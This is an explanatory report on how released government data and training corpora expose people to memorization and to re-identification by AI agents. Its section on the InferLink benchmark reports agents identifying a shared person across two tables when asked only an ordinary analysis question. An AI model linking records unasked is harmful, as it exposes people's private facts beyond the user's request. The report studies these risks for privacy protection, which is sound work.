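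The mix of real and invented addresses may be changing as models grow. Asked to list Enron addresses without being given any names, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced only 50 real ones, but 82 percent of the addresses it listed were genuine. Enron's emails are unusually well known and widely copied, so this figure may not apply to other people's details.

### What membership inference adds

Membership inference means judging whether a given item was in a model's training corpus. If it worked well, an attacker could use it to sort memorized email addresses from invented ones. Researchers usually score such tests on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Luo and colleagues tried eight tests on passages containing email addresses, and nearly all the scores for mGPT3-13B were between 0.5 and 0.6.

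Even with a much better test, most of the addresses an attacker flagged could be wrong. If the test flagged half of the 374 real addresses from GPT-J-6B and only 5 percent of the other 4,589 strings, it would pick out 187 real addresses and about 229 wrong ones.

Al Sahili and colleagues tested the same idea on longer passages. They had a model produce several possible endings for each passage, then used membership tests to choose the one most likely to be in the corpus. Most of the tests did no better than picking the ending the model gave the highest probability, and the best did only slightly better.

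Some earlier successes may also have had little to do with memorization. On one popular benchmark, the passages inside and outside the corpus came from different periods. Maricato showed that a simple classifier could tell them apart from their words alone, without using the language model, with a score of 0.97. On a fairer benchmark, the classifier scored 0.65, and adding information from the model's outputs did not significantly improve the score.

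Low average scores do not rule out danger for particular people. Maricato cites work on medical models in which the average was near chance but a small group of patients was highly exposed. A record with a weak membership signal may also still be extractable. Al Sahili and colleagues describe experiments in which Jamie Hayes and colleagues ran one of the strongest membership tests on models with up to a billion weights. How easily the test detected an item did not directly predict whether anyone could extract it.

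For a model trained on the public web, learning that a page was in the training data usually reveals only that the page was public. Learning that a person's record was included is more sensitive when everyone in the data has a private fact in common. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a particular disease, proof that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis, even if the model never repeated any of the record. Similarly, if a model were trained only on the case files of people receiving a certain benefit, proof of inclusion would reveal that someone received it.

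Membership tests can also work better on documents that an organization gives a model to search. Makhlouf and colleagues tried to tell which records were in such a collection and scored between 0.58 and 0.90, depending on the dataset. An agency that connects a chatbot to its own files may therefore reveal whose records it holds, even if no model is trained on them.

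## Does released government data reach the models, and do they memorize it?

Text from government websites certainly reaches the training corpora of language models. Researchers know much less about data files. Most of what they know concerns one table, an extract from a Census Bureau survey that machine learning students have practised on since the 1990s. Several models can reproduce its first rows exactly, but tests of the other rows have found almost no memorization.

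### Crawls and collections

Most large corpora begin with a web crawl, in which software follows links and saves the text of each page. Many developers use crawls published by Common Crawl, a non-profit. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, and found that a significant portion of its text came from .gov sites, which are reserved for US government bodies. Military sites supplied 33.9 million tokens from 58,394 pages.

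AI companies rarely disclose enough about their training data for anyone to repeat this count on a current commercial model. Counting by web address also misses government material copied to other sites. For example, part of a survey file reprinted in a programming tutorial on a .com site counts as commercial text.

Some developers seek out government pages because US federal works carry no copyright. *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open corpus built mainly from text that is free to reuse, drew on a list of addresses for US federal and military sites and for foreign governments such as the Czech, Hungarian and Dutch. Two of its developers checked every domain on the list. The team then took the matching pages from existing web datasets, removed spam sites with official-looking addresses and tried to drop sites that reserved rights. These checks deal with copyright and quality, but a document free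 of copyright can still contain someone's Social Security number, as the Kennedy records did.

Data files seem to reach models less often than web pages do. Researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, removed the content of UK government websites from a model and measured how well it still answered citizens' questions. They did this through unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer reproduces chosen data. They also tested whether models knew what was in the datasets on data.gov.uk, the government's open data portal. The websites were an important source, though more for some subjects than others, but the portal was not. Elena Simperl, the institute's research director, writes in *Why AI agents are ignoring government data* that even AI agents that can search the web tend to miss such files. She says public datasets are so scattered and hard to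 use that the agents take statistics from less reliable sites instead.

### Publishing for AI

The US Department of Commerce wants its data to reach AI models. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* guidelines, issued in January 2025, came from a working group chaired by the Census Bureau's chief scientist. The group confirmed that companies train models on many of the department's resources, which include more than 150,000 datasets. It wanted AI products to give accurate figures and to favour official sources over others.

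Much of the guidelines' advice is about making files easy for software to find and read. They recommend that websites have clear site maps and a permissive robots.txt, the file that lists which pages crawlers may collect. They also recommend that research papers be in HTML, the format of ordinary web pages, and that tables be available in open formats such as CSV, a plain-text file with one line per row. They favor long written descriptions, because these are useful for training, and suggest publishing raw data alongside processed versions where possible.

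The same advice indicates which files crawlers usually miss. The department advises against using PDFs for data because they mix text, images and complicated layouts, and software that reads scanned pages makes mistakes. It advises against publishing a table only in Excel because Excel files have size limits and depend on one company's software. A general crawl probably also misses much of the data in compressed archives or behind a query interface, although the guidelines recommend both for developers who want a particular dataset. Agencies that stop relying on PDFs and spreadsheets will make their data more useful, but they will also remove an unintended obstacle to some of their files entering the corpora.

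The guidelines contain little about privacy. Under them, a robots.txt file should still protect sensitive data, usage policies should state any privacy restrictions, and staff should take difficult questions to the department's lawyers. They include a caution that raw data that identify people cannot always be public. Otherwise, the guidelines are written as if officials have already decided whether a dataset may be published. That is reasonable in a guide to formats, but it leaves open whether a review designed for human readers is enough for files that companies will copy into a training corpus.

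The department recommends that AI products look up its statistics rather than quote them from memory, because remembered figures may be out of date or wrong. An agency could allow crawlers used for lookup and disallow those that collect training data, since robots.txt can set different rules for different crawlers. This protection is limited because a crawler can ignore the file, and the file does not cover copies on other sites.

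### What filtering leaves behind

Developers usually clean a crawl before training on it. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, checked how much personal information remained in CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions. Its curators used Common Crawl archives from 2014 to 2022, removed sexual and toxic material and duplicates, and ran a face detector. The software that downloads the images blurs the detected faces unless the user turns this off.

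In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random 0.1 percent of the collection, about 12.8 million items. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible names, card numbers and identity numbers. Many flags were false alarms, such as random strings of digits, so the researchers checked the flagged items by eye. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences, Social Security numbers and birth certificates, some belonging to children. From the sample they estimated that the full collection contains at least 136,000 images of résumés of people who can be found online.

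The curators describe no cleaning step that looks for identity documents, so the passports and cards show what enters a corpus unchecked, not that a filter failed. The face blurring is a better test of filtering. In the curators' own trial, the detector found about 90.5 percent of faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that it still missed real faces in at least 100 million images, though that is less than 1 percent of the collection.

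CommonPool is a collection of images, so the figures don't directly apply to text corpora or government files. But tools that search text for personal details have similar weaknesses. They recognize names and standard patterns of digits but miss details that fit no pattern. If officials overlook a name in a transcript, as happened with the Epstein files, they can't count on a developer's filter to catch it.

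Removing the source prevents only later copies. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked when Hong and colleagues tried them, but by then users had downloaded CommonPool and its sister datasets about 2.2 million times. The audit did not test whether models trained on the collection can reproduce any of these documents.

### Can a model recite a survey file?

The best-studied government table is Adult, which two researchers extracted from a Census Bureau survey and gave to a public archive of machine-learning data in 1996. Its main file has 32,561 rows, one per person, and 15 columns, including age, education, occupation, marital status and whether the person earned more than $50,000. Students use it to practise predicting income. One column, the final weight, estimates how many people in the population each respondent represents. The weight is nearly unique to each row and cannot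 be worked out from the other columns, so a model that gives the right weight for a row has almost certainly seen that row.

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) designed four tests for whether a model has memorized a table and ran them on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Elephants Never Forget*. Each test gives the model part of the table's CSV file and asks for an exact continuation. This works because a CSV file is ordinary text that a model can learn to continue. Nnona (2026) repeated the tests on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much newer Google model, in *CoRTeC*. The table shows the result of each test for Adult.

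| Test | What the model receives | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the file | The start of the file | Memorized | Rows 2 to 25 exactly right |
| Next row | Consecutive rows from a random position | No evidence | 0 of 25 |
| Missing value | A random row without its final weight | No evidence | 0 of 25 |
| Start of the next row | Consecutive rows from a random position; only the first token counts | No evidence | 8 of 25 |

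Always choosing the most common token would have scored 7 of 25 in the last test, so Gemini's score of 8 is no evidence of memorization. Its recitation of the opening is strong evidence, because it also gave the right final weights for those 24 rows.

Nnona also found that Gemini copied these rows even when not asked to continue the file. As a control for a method of making synthetic data, Nnona gave Gemini only Adult's column names and asked it to write new rows. In batches of 300, 208 to 211 rows were exact copies of rows in the public file. The copies came from only 22 to 24 different rows, each repeated about nine times. Someone who asks a model for invented records may therefore receive records of real people. When Gemini worked from noisy statistics about the data instead, it copied none of these rows.

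Twenty-five attempts at random rows are too few to show that Gemini has memorized nothing else. If it could complete one row in 20, or about 1,600 rows in all, the chance that 25 random attempts would all miss is 0.95^25, or about 28 percent. Bordt and colleagues note that all four tests can prove memorization but can't rule it out, since a model may have retained rows that these prompts fail to bring out.

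In a larger test, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, gave six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 250 attempts each at completing random Adult rows. None completed a single row. One set of their scores must be wrong, because on Iris, a small table of flower measurements, one model reportedly completed 182 of 250 rows without ever getting the first token of a row right. The zeros on Adult agree with the other two studies, but this error is a reason to treat them with some caution.

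Silvestri and colleagues then tried an easier test. They hid about a fifth of the columns in unusual rows and offered the models five possible sets of values, only one of which was real. On Adult, six models chose the real values more often than random guessing would. The researchers treat this as a sign that the models had already seen the data. It is weak evidence that a model remembers any particular person's row, because the wrong options combined values from elsewhere in the table, and a model that had never seen Adult could still reject an option that gave a 19-year-old a doctorate. The researchers accept that their test does not show exactly what a model knows about the table.

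Between these extremes, a model may be able to describe a file without being able to reproduce its contents. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports a small check in which Qwen2.5-32B recognized the Adult dataset by name and described its uses, but did not reproduce the column names exactly.

### Why the first rows?

Every row of Adult became public in the same file at the same time, so publication alone doesn't explain why a model is more likely to recite row 20 than row 20,000. Bordt and Nnona both point to differences in how often people have copied the rows. Tutorials and shared notebooks, which mix code with its output, often print the first few rows of a table to show what it looks like. Almost all the rows Gemini copied came from the first 27. One exception was row 32,560, the second-last in the file, and tutorials sometimes print the end of a table too.

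The other tables in the 2024 study fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized the opening rows of all six tables that had been freely available online before 2021. GPT-4 could also complete random rows of four of them, including a table of health measurements from Pima Indian patients. Those four have fewer than 1,000 rows each, so a tutorial or code repository can easily include the whole file. The other two, Adult and a table of Californian house prices, have more than 20,000 rows each.

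Repetition is therefore the most likely explanation, and it fits the finding that models rarely produced an Enron email address unless the training data contained dozens of copies. This is an inference, because nobody outside the companies can count how often each row appears in the training data of GPT-4 or Gemini. Developers may also keep only the beginning of long files, which would produce the same pattern.

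Tests on other files provide limited evidence. Bordt and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized two tables made from the 2022 American Community Survey, but that survey came out after the models' training data ended. The result shows that the tests do not raise false alarms. It does not show whether models memorize the Census Bureau's own public files. The models could name the columns in a table of credit records but could not recite the table, which people could download only after registering. Bordt and colleagues suggest that registration may have kept the file out of the training data. It may also have discouraged people from copying the file.

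Adult appears to be the only government survey file that researchers have tested for memorization on models that could have trained on it, and it is an extract that outsiders made for teaching. Nnona also used a federal health survey, but ran the memorization tests only on Adult. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reviewed five papers that measured how well language models handle tables. All five used public datasets that are almost certainly in training corpora, and none checked whether the models had already seen them. None of the studies described here tested benefit records, hospital files or released case files.

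A row that a model reproduces from the Adult dataset gives a person's age, occupation and marital status, but no name or address, and no location except country of origin. To identify the person, an attacker would have to link the row to a source that includes names. As with any other survey record, the attacker would then have to doubt whether the match was unique and whether the person was in the sample. Anyone can download Adult, so a model that reproduces it gives an attacker nothing new. Memorization would matter more for a file that an agency had withdrawn, such as the Australian medical bills. How much of that file a model retained would probably depend on how many people had copied the rows before the withdrawal.

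Released documents such as the Enron emails often contain names, so a model that recites one can expose someone without any linking.

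## What changes when an AI agent does the linking?

Until recently, linking a nameless record to a person took a specialist. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to devise their own scoring method for the Netflix ratings, and Culnane and colleagues searched the Australian medical bills for one public figure at a time. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write that people in such files were protected because identifying them took expertise, algorithms written for each dataset, and hours of checking by hand. In US law, the privacy that comes from information being scattered and hard to assemble is called "practical obscurity".

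An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as web search and code. It can read a record, run searches, compare the results and write its own matching program, while the user only describes the task. In 2026, several research groups tested how much of the manual work of linking records this removes.

### The Netflix match without custom code

Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack using agents instead of the hand-built algorithm. They drew three random samples of 1,000 subscribers from the released ratings. For each target, they copied two to eight ratings and added errors by giving each rating a 50% chance of moving by one star and shifting each date by up to 21 days. The agent received the altered ratings, the 1,000 nameless records and a plain-language instruction to compare them. It could run code but could not search the web.

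The table gives the percentage of targets each method found. The classical method is Narayanan and Shmatikov's, which accepts two dates as a match if they fall within a tolerance the researcher sets.

| Ratings known | Classical, 14-day tolerance | Classical, 21-day tolerance | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 6 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| 4 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
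| 2 | 56.0 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 53.3 |

With eight ratings, the choice of method hardly matters because the records are distinctive enough for any sensible method to find them. With two ratings, GPT-5 found 79.2 percent and the classical method found 56.0 percent. This comparison slightly favors GPT-5, because the classical method's 14-day tolerance rejects about a third of the correct dates when the researchers have moved them by up to 21 days. A fairer version of the classical method found 60.2 percent. Claude 4.5 did worse than both versions, and its results varied widely from one draw to the next. Ko and colleagues found that it often left several candidates unresolved where GPT-5 went on to use weaker evidence, such as how close the dates were.

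The pool of 1,000 was much smaller than the 480,000 subscribers in the original file and always contained the target. The attacker still has to know two of the person's ratings. But the experiment shows that someone with no algorithm of their own can now match or beat an algorithm that took experts to design.

### Search histories and interview transcripts

For the AOL searches, the agent had no list of candidates. Ko and colleagues used a model to discard histories in which users had searched for their own names, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers corroborated 10 of them from public sources. In 2006 the New York Times reporters had started from a user's own name, which none of these histories contained. The 10 matches are strong but unconfirmed, because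 nobody asked the people involved. The result of 10 out of 40 is also not a rate for AOL's users, because the researchers picked the histories for their detail. Where a match is right, it links a person's name to every search they made about illness, debt or a family crisis.

Interview transcripts are closer to the documents that governments release. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, conducted by an AI system, about how people used AI at work, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. Agents linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to one of them. Each attempt cost less than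 50 cents and took about four minutes. Li had similar success typing the requests into ordinary chatbots with web search, without writing any code.

Two other groups tried to identify the scientists in the same interviews. Ko and colleagues also counted six matches. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) counted nine among the 33 interviews that discussed past research, and proposed two more that the transcripts contradicted. Li's six matches were a quarter of the 24 scientists who had mentioned a publication Li could look for. Each of the three studies matched only 5 to 7 percent of all 125 scientists, and no participant has confirmed a match.

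Li notified Anthropic within a day of the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts published and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". An agency that redacts because the law requires it could not give that answer as easily.

Ordinary conversation seems to yield much less. Ko and colleagues selected 30 ChatGPT conversations that touched on private matters, masked names and email addresses, and gave them all to an agent. The agent correctly named one person, which the researchers could check because the logs came from their own small group. Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad group of people.

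### Linking that nobody requested

In all these tests the researchers asked for an identity. Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark, InferLink, to test whether agents link records when the user wants something else. Each case has two small tables of invented people, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five details, two of them rare. In one case the first table lists customers, the second lists anonymous product reviewers, and the user asks whether people who write reviews spend more. The researchers then made two other requests about the same data, one to find anyone who appears in both tables and one to find a particular customer. Each percentage below covers 60 cases.

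| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis question | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find this particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 46 of the 60 cases where nobody had asked it to. None of the agents refused the ordinary question, and they had little reason to, since nothing in it looked like an attack.

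The benchmark does push agents towards linking, because the researchers kept only tasks that need both tables, and a natural way to answer the question about spending is to work out which reviewer is which customer. Real files are also longer than ten rows and contain near-duplicates. Even so, the situation is common enough in an office. An official might give an agent a nameless staff health survey and a register of who attended a training course, and ask whether training reduces sick leave. If the agent joins the two files row by row, the official may get back a colleague's diagnosis without having looked for it, whereas re-identification is usually pictured as the work of an attacker.

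### Searching among 89,000 accounts

Lermen and colleagues ran the largest tests, which covered people who post online under pseudonyms. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles in their forum biographies. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67 percent) and misidentified 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

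To see how the method scales, the researchers replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of model calls. One model summarizes what each person has revealed, a search picks out the most similar accounts, and stronger models choose among those and rate their confidence. The researchers gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At a threshold where 99 percent of its matches were right, it found 45.1 percent of the people. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1 percent, though that method needs data in neat columns and was unlikely to do well on forum posts. The system's performance declined slowly as the number of accounts grew. At a threshold where 90 percent of its matches were right, it found 68 percent of people among 1,000 accounts and 55 percent among 89,000.

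How much people had revealed mattered more than how many people were in the pool. In one test, the researchers split each Reddit user's film comments between two sets of forums and tried to match the two halves. At 90 percent accuracy, the system matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Every target in these tests had a match waiting to be found, which an attacker with a real file can't assume. Let π be the share of nameless records whose subject is in the named source. Let *T* be the share of those that the attack matches correctly, *F* the share it matches wrongly, and *G* the share of all other records to which it attaches a name anyway. The proportion of proposed names that are right is then

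π*T* / (π*T* + π*F* + (1 − π)*G*)

In a hypothetical attack on 10,000 records, *T* is 50 percent and *F* and *G* are both 5 percent. If every record has a match, the attacker gets 5,000 right names and 500 wrong ones, so 91 percent of the names are right. If only 100 records have a match, the same attack produces 50 right names and 500 wrong ones, so 9 percent are right.

An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match, one version of their system would still find at least 9 percent of the matchable users, and 90 percent of the names it gave would be right. Their test was too small to support this estimate. To be that accurate, the system could wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people without a match, and the researchers tested it on about 5,000 such people. Even if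 it made no errors on those 5,000, its true error rate could still be six in 10,000, and then fewer than 2 percent of the names would be right. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is unstable when matches are this rare.

### When the model already knows the person

The transcripts and forum posts also leave open how much the agents found by searching and how much they knew from training. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) built a test to separate the two. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions and had linked to a web page about themselves. A model used facts from those pages to write an imaginary interview with each person about using AI at work, and the researchers redacted names and other direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The researchers then ran 15 configurations of AI models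 on the interviews and blocked search results from the forum.

The five best configurations identified 47.0 to 48.3 percent of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. An answer counted as correct if any name in it was right, and the models often gave several. For the six strongest configurations with search, only 18 to 45 percent of all the names offered were right. Among names the models rated as high confidence, 89 to 97 percent were right, so an attacker could discard most of the bad guesses without checking them.

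Without any web access, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and a third open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still identified 15 to 28 percent. The interviews were new, so no model had memorized them. But the models had retained public knowledge about the people, and that knowledge played the same role as the voter list in Massachusetts. A model's memory can therefore serve as auxiliary information even if the released file never enters a training corpus, as long as the corpus contained something about the person.

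Wen and Li also looked at when a name first appeared in each search. For Kimi K3, 22.4 percent of interviews ended in a correct name that the model had typed into a query before any search result contained it, which suggests it was checking a guess. Another 19.1 percent ended in a name that it searched for only after finding it in the results. When the researchers reran both groups without search, the model still got 81 percent of the first group right, but only 25 percent of the second. Recall and search therefore contributed about equally for Kimi K3, while the two Gemini models relied much more on search.

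Kimi K3 gave a correct high-confidence name for 39.4 percent of the interviews with search and 12.3 percent from recall alone. Search was also the main bottleneck, because even the best configuration's searches found the right person only 53.3 percent of the time. Once the right person appeared in the results, the models named that person about nine times in ten.

### From 48 percent to 3.4 percent

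Wen and Li also ran agents on all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, and the match rate was far lower. A first pass produced 124 high-confidence answers, but 60 of them pointed only to the published dataset and three to a business. The researchers repeated the promising cases up to four times and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs, twice with high confidence. That left 43 verified matches, or 3.4 percent of the interviews.

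"Verified" here means the agents answered consistently. A model can settle on the same wrong person four times, and there is no list of true identities to check against, so the figure could be too high. It could also be too low, because the runs mostly used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and the rule discarded anyone who surfaced only once or twice. Both errors are probably smaller than the gap between 3.4 and 48 percent, most of which comes from who was in the test.

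The 822 people had all chosen to talk about themselves in public and had web pages to link to. Journalists, filmmakers and company founders made up more than two-fifths of them. The model that wrote the imaginary interviews was also told to include as many of each person's published facts as would sound natural, so the transcripts contained details known to be on the web. Even within this group, results varied widely by occupation. Averaged across configurations, the models correctly named 51 percent of the professors with high confidence, compared with 6 percent of the actors. Professors are less famous, but a research topic and a university can identify one person, while a whole cast shares a film credit.

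The other studies have the same selection bias. The Hacker News users had published their own LinkedIn addresses, and the AOL histories were unusually detailed. Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates may be too high for people who try harder to hide, but argue that the rate of wrong names should carry over better. That argument is doubtful for any file in which many subjects have no findable match, as the arithmetic above suggests.

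Wrong names also hurt people. When the search had found the right person but the model chose another answer, 81.6 percent of the answers named a specific stranger. If the record is a benefit claim or a police interview, that stranger appears to have made the claim or given the interview.

### What has anyone tried on government microdata?

None of these experiments gave an agent a government survey file, a hospital file or a released case file. The closest is a Swiss study of location data, the kind that phone apps collect and data brokers sell. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 consenting participants and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the coordinates and had to find each person's name from public sources. It named 19 people, 18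 of them correctly. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average.

The researchers checked manually and found that 25 of the 43 were identifiable, and the agent identified 72 percent of those 25. They compare this with a 2007 study by John Krumm, who had location traces from 172 drivers and could name about 5 percent by looking up their home addresses in an online phone directory. Some of the improvement comes from better address data and the greater amount of information on the web, and the simulated traces may have been cleaner than real ones. Thees and colleagues ran each case once and did not time a human analyst, so the study can't show how much the agent itself added.

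The agent also used a government release, the Swiss federal register of buildings, as auxiliary information. The register shows how many homes each address contains, and the agent used this to check whether an address could point to a single household. An agency that publishes such a register reveals no one's movements, but it makes location files from other sources easier to trace to people.

The risk to official statistics has so far been argued rather than demonstrated. In *AI Threats to Official Statistics*, written for the Association of Public Data Users, Johnson and Williams (2026) argue that AI helps a snoop in two ways: by finding and combining scattered sources, and by filling in figures that an agency has withheld, as in a Sudoku. The location study and the online experiments support the first point. The second has weaker support, because the Census Bureau rebuilt its 2010 records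 with conventional optimization software. An agent might save the snoop from writing the code, but the experiments described here did not test that.

Survey microdata will probably be harder for agents to link to named people than interviews are. The agents succeeded where a record repeated something that the person, an employer or a journal had also put online. A row in the American Community Survey mostly holds facts that few people publish, such as how they travel to work, and the survey's small sample and large districts would leave most proposed matches in doubt. Hospital files look more exposed. Yoo and colleagues matched them to local news reports of accidents, and agents make it easy to read thousands of such reports. Redacted transcripts and emails are probably more exposed still, since they resemble the text agents have already worked on.

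### What each correct name costs

The older findings about uniqueness still hold, because an agent cannot tell two identical rows apart. But agents can use more kinds of details as quasi-identifiers. A model can search for a turn of phrase or a description of a research project, which were of little use to a matching algorithm that needed columns.

The larger change is in cost. Thees and colleagues spent about $96 in model fees to get 18 correct names, or a little over $5 each. Li's six matches cost at most $2 each, and those on Hacker News cost between $1.50 and $6. These figures leave out the researchers' time building and checking the systems, and they come from groups in which matches were common. In a file of a million rows where one person in 1,000 could be found, trying every row at $2.24 would cost over $2,000 per correct name, not counting the work of sorting out the wrong ones.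 Attacking a whole survey file is therefore still expensive, although an attacker could try the unusual rows first, but it no longer takes much money or skill to identify the person in one interview or find one neighbour's hospital stay.

Agents also make it cheaper to collect the information about named people that an attacker needs to match against de-identified records. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that wrote dossiers on consenting volunteers from sources that anyone can query online. On questions about family, relationships and location, it did as well as professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate and estimated that the same work would take a person a median of 30 hours, though they may never have done such work themselves. The agent started from a name, so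 this was not re-identification. But cheaper dossiers weaken Barth-Jones's reassuring figures for Safe Harbor data, which assume that an attacker knows very little about each person.

Any measured risk also applies only to the attacker that was tested. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, propose a way to certify how far a given attack can narrow down the subject of a document, and they warn that a new model, a new prompt or a newer copy of the web requires recalibration. On 143 of the imaginary interviews, each solved by at least one model, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42 percent with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95 percent. An agency that had cleared a file against the first model would have needed to retest it 15 months later.

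## What can rules on release guarantee?

A rule on releasing data can be more useful than a test against today's AI models if it also protects against attackers nobody has tested. The hardest attacker for any rule to protect against has a capable model, a copy of every other public file and unlimited time.

### Coarsening: four firms in two towns

Dwork and the co-signatories describe an invented county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. An exact figure for a single firm would reveal its size, so the agency combines the two firms in each town into one "beer-related" total. Suppose, to add numbers to their example, that the two North Bend firms together employ 57 people and the two South Bend firms employ 37. If the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler publish their own staff numbers, 40 and 12, anyone can calculate that North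 Bend's bottler has 57 − 40 = 17 employees and South Bend's brewery has 37 − 12 = 25.

The agency followed the rule, since each total covers more than one firm. It had no control over what the two firms published, and an AI agent with web search could probably find their annual reports in minutes.

In the original example, the attacker doesn't need the firms' own figures. The agency also publishes county totals for brewing (65) and for publicly owned firms (52), which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. Both totals include the North Bend brewery, so South Bend's brewery must employ 13 more people than its bottler. Together those two employ 37, so the brewery has 25 and the bottler 12. The attacker can then work out the North Bend figures.

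Rounding helps, but less than it seems to, because an attacker can combine rounded totals. If the agency rounds to the nearest ten, North Bend's 57 becomes 60, which could mean anything from 55 to 64. An attacker who knows the brewery's 40 learns only that the bottler has 15 to 24 employees. But the county's bottling total of 29 becomes 30, meaning 25 to 34, and subtracting South Bend's 12 leaves 13 to 22 for the bottler. Together, the two totals narrow the range to 15 to 22. Quinterno adds that rounding gives small counts little protection and stops columns from adding up.

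The same subtraction can reveal suppressed figures. If a table shows 57 for the town and 40 for the brewery, readers can work out that the bottler's blank cell is 17, so the agency has to withhold another figure. Quinterno warns that these extra suppressions can spread through other tables.

Separate releases of coarsened records can also reveal more together than each does alone. Suppose two hospitals publish patient files without names, and each groups ages and districts until every patient looks the same as at least four others. A woman has attended both hospitals. In one file, the five patients who match her age and district have five different diagnoses. Only one of these, diabetes, also appears among the patients who match her in the other file. A neighbour who knows about both visits can work out that she has diabetes, though both hospitals followed their rules. OpenDP's *CS208 annotated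 bibliography*, a university reading list on privacy, includes a 2008 paper on this kind of attack and a 2013 account of a subtraction attack on Israel's census.

An official who checks one table at a time could approve every release in these examples. One reason, according to *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025), is that people tend to think of data as either leaked or safe, but the risk is a change in probabilities, which people estimate badly when the data have many columns.

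Coarsening is enough for some statistics. Dwork and the co-signatories accept that it worked for most national totals, including the main economic indicators. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, accepts coarsening and suppression for statistics that are already coarse and few in number. These methods can work there because an attacker needs about as many independent totals as there are unknown values. A single national figure for brewery workers gives an attacker one equation with thousands of unknowns. A brewery that subtracts its own staff learns only the total for all the others, which is harmless as long as no single rival employs most of the industry's workers.

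But most people who use local data want many detailed figures. *A new threat to economic data*, from the US think tank EIG, suggests that without adding noise, agencies might have to publish brewery employment only for whole states. *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* (2026), from the non-profit Population Reference Bureau (PRB), notes that before the June 2026 order, agencies had generally not relied on coarsening as their main defence.

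### Why nobody can weaken differential privacy afterwards

*Anonymity and privacy* (Stoyanovich, 2024) describes a way to ask a class a sensitive question. Each student flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the student flips again and says "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A student whose true answer is yes therefore says "yes" three times in four, and a student whose true answer is no says it one time in four.

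Each reply is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other. This satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon of ln 3, about 1.1, so an attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 75 percent certain of a student's true answer.

Now suppose a company trains a model on the replies. The student's true answer can affect the model only through the reply, so nothing the model outputs can be more than three times as likely for one truth as for the other. The general proof is short. Let *M* be the protected publishing method, *D* and *D*′ two datasets that differ in one person's record, *f* any later processing, and *T* any set of final results. Let *S* be all the publications that *f* would turn into something in *T*. Then

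Pr[*f*(*M*(*D*)) ∈ *T*] = Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] = e^ε × Pr[*f*(*M*(*D*′)) ∈ *T*]

The random choices made in training a model do not depend on the confidential data. The inequality holds for each possible set of choices, so it holds on average.

An agency that publishes this way does not have to predict how large future models will be or how much they will memorize. Even a model that reproduced the whole protected file would reveal nothing about a person beyond what the file already revealed. This is the only rule in this section that holds whatever an attacker does next. But the theorem only preserves the limit the agency chose, and the 2020 census total of 19.61 was so loose that it guaranteed little protection.

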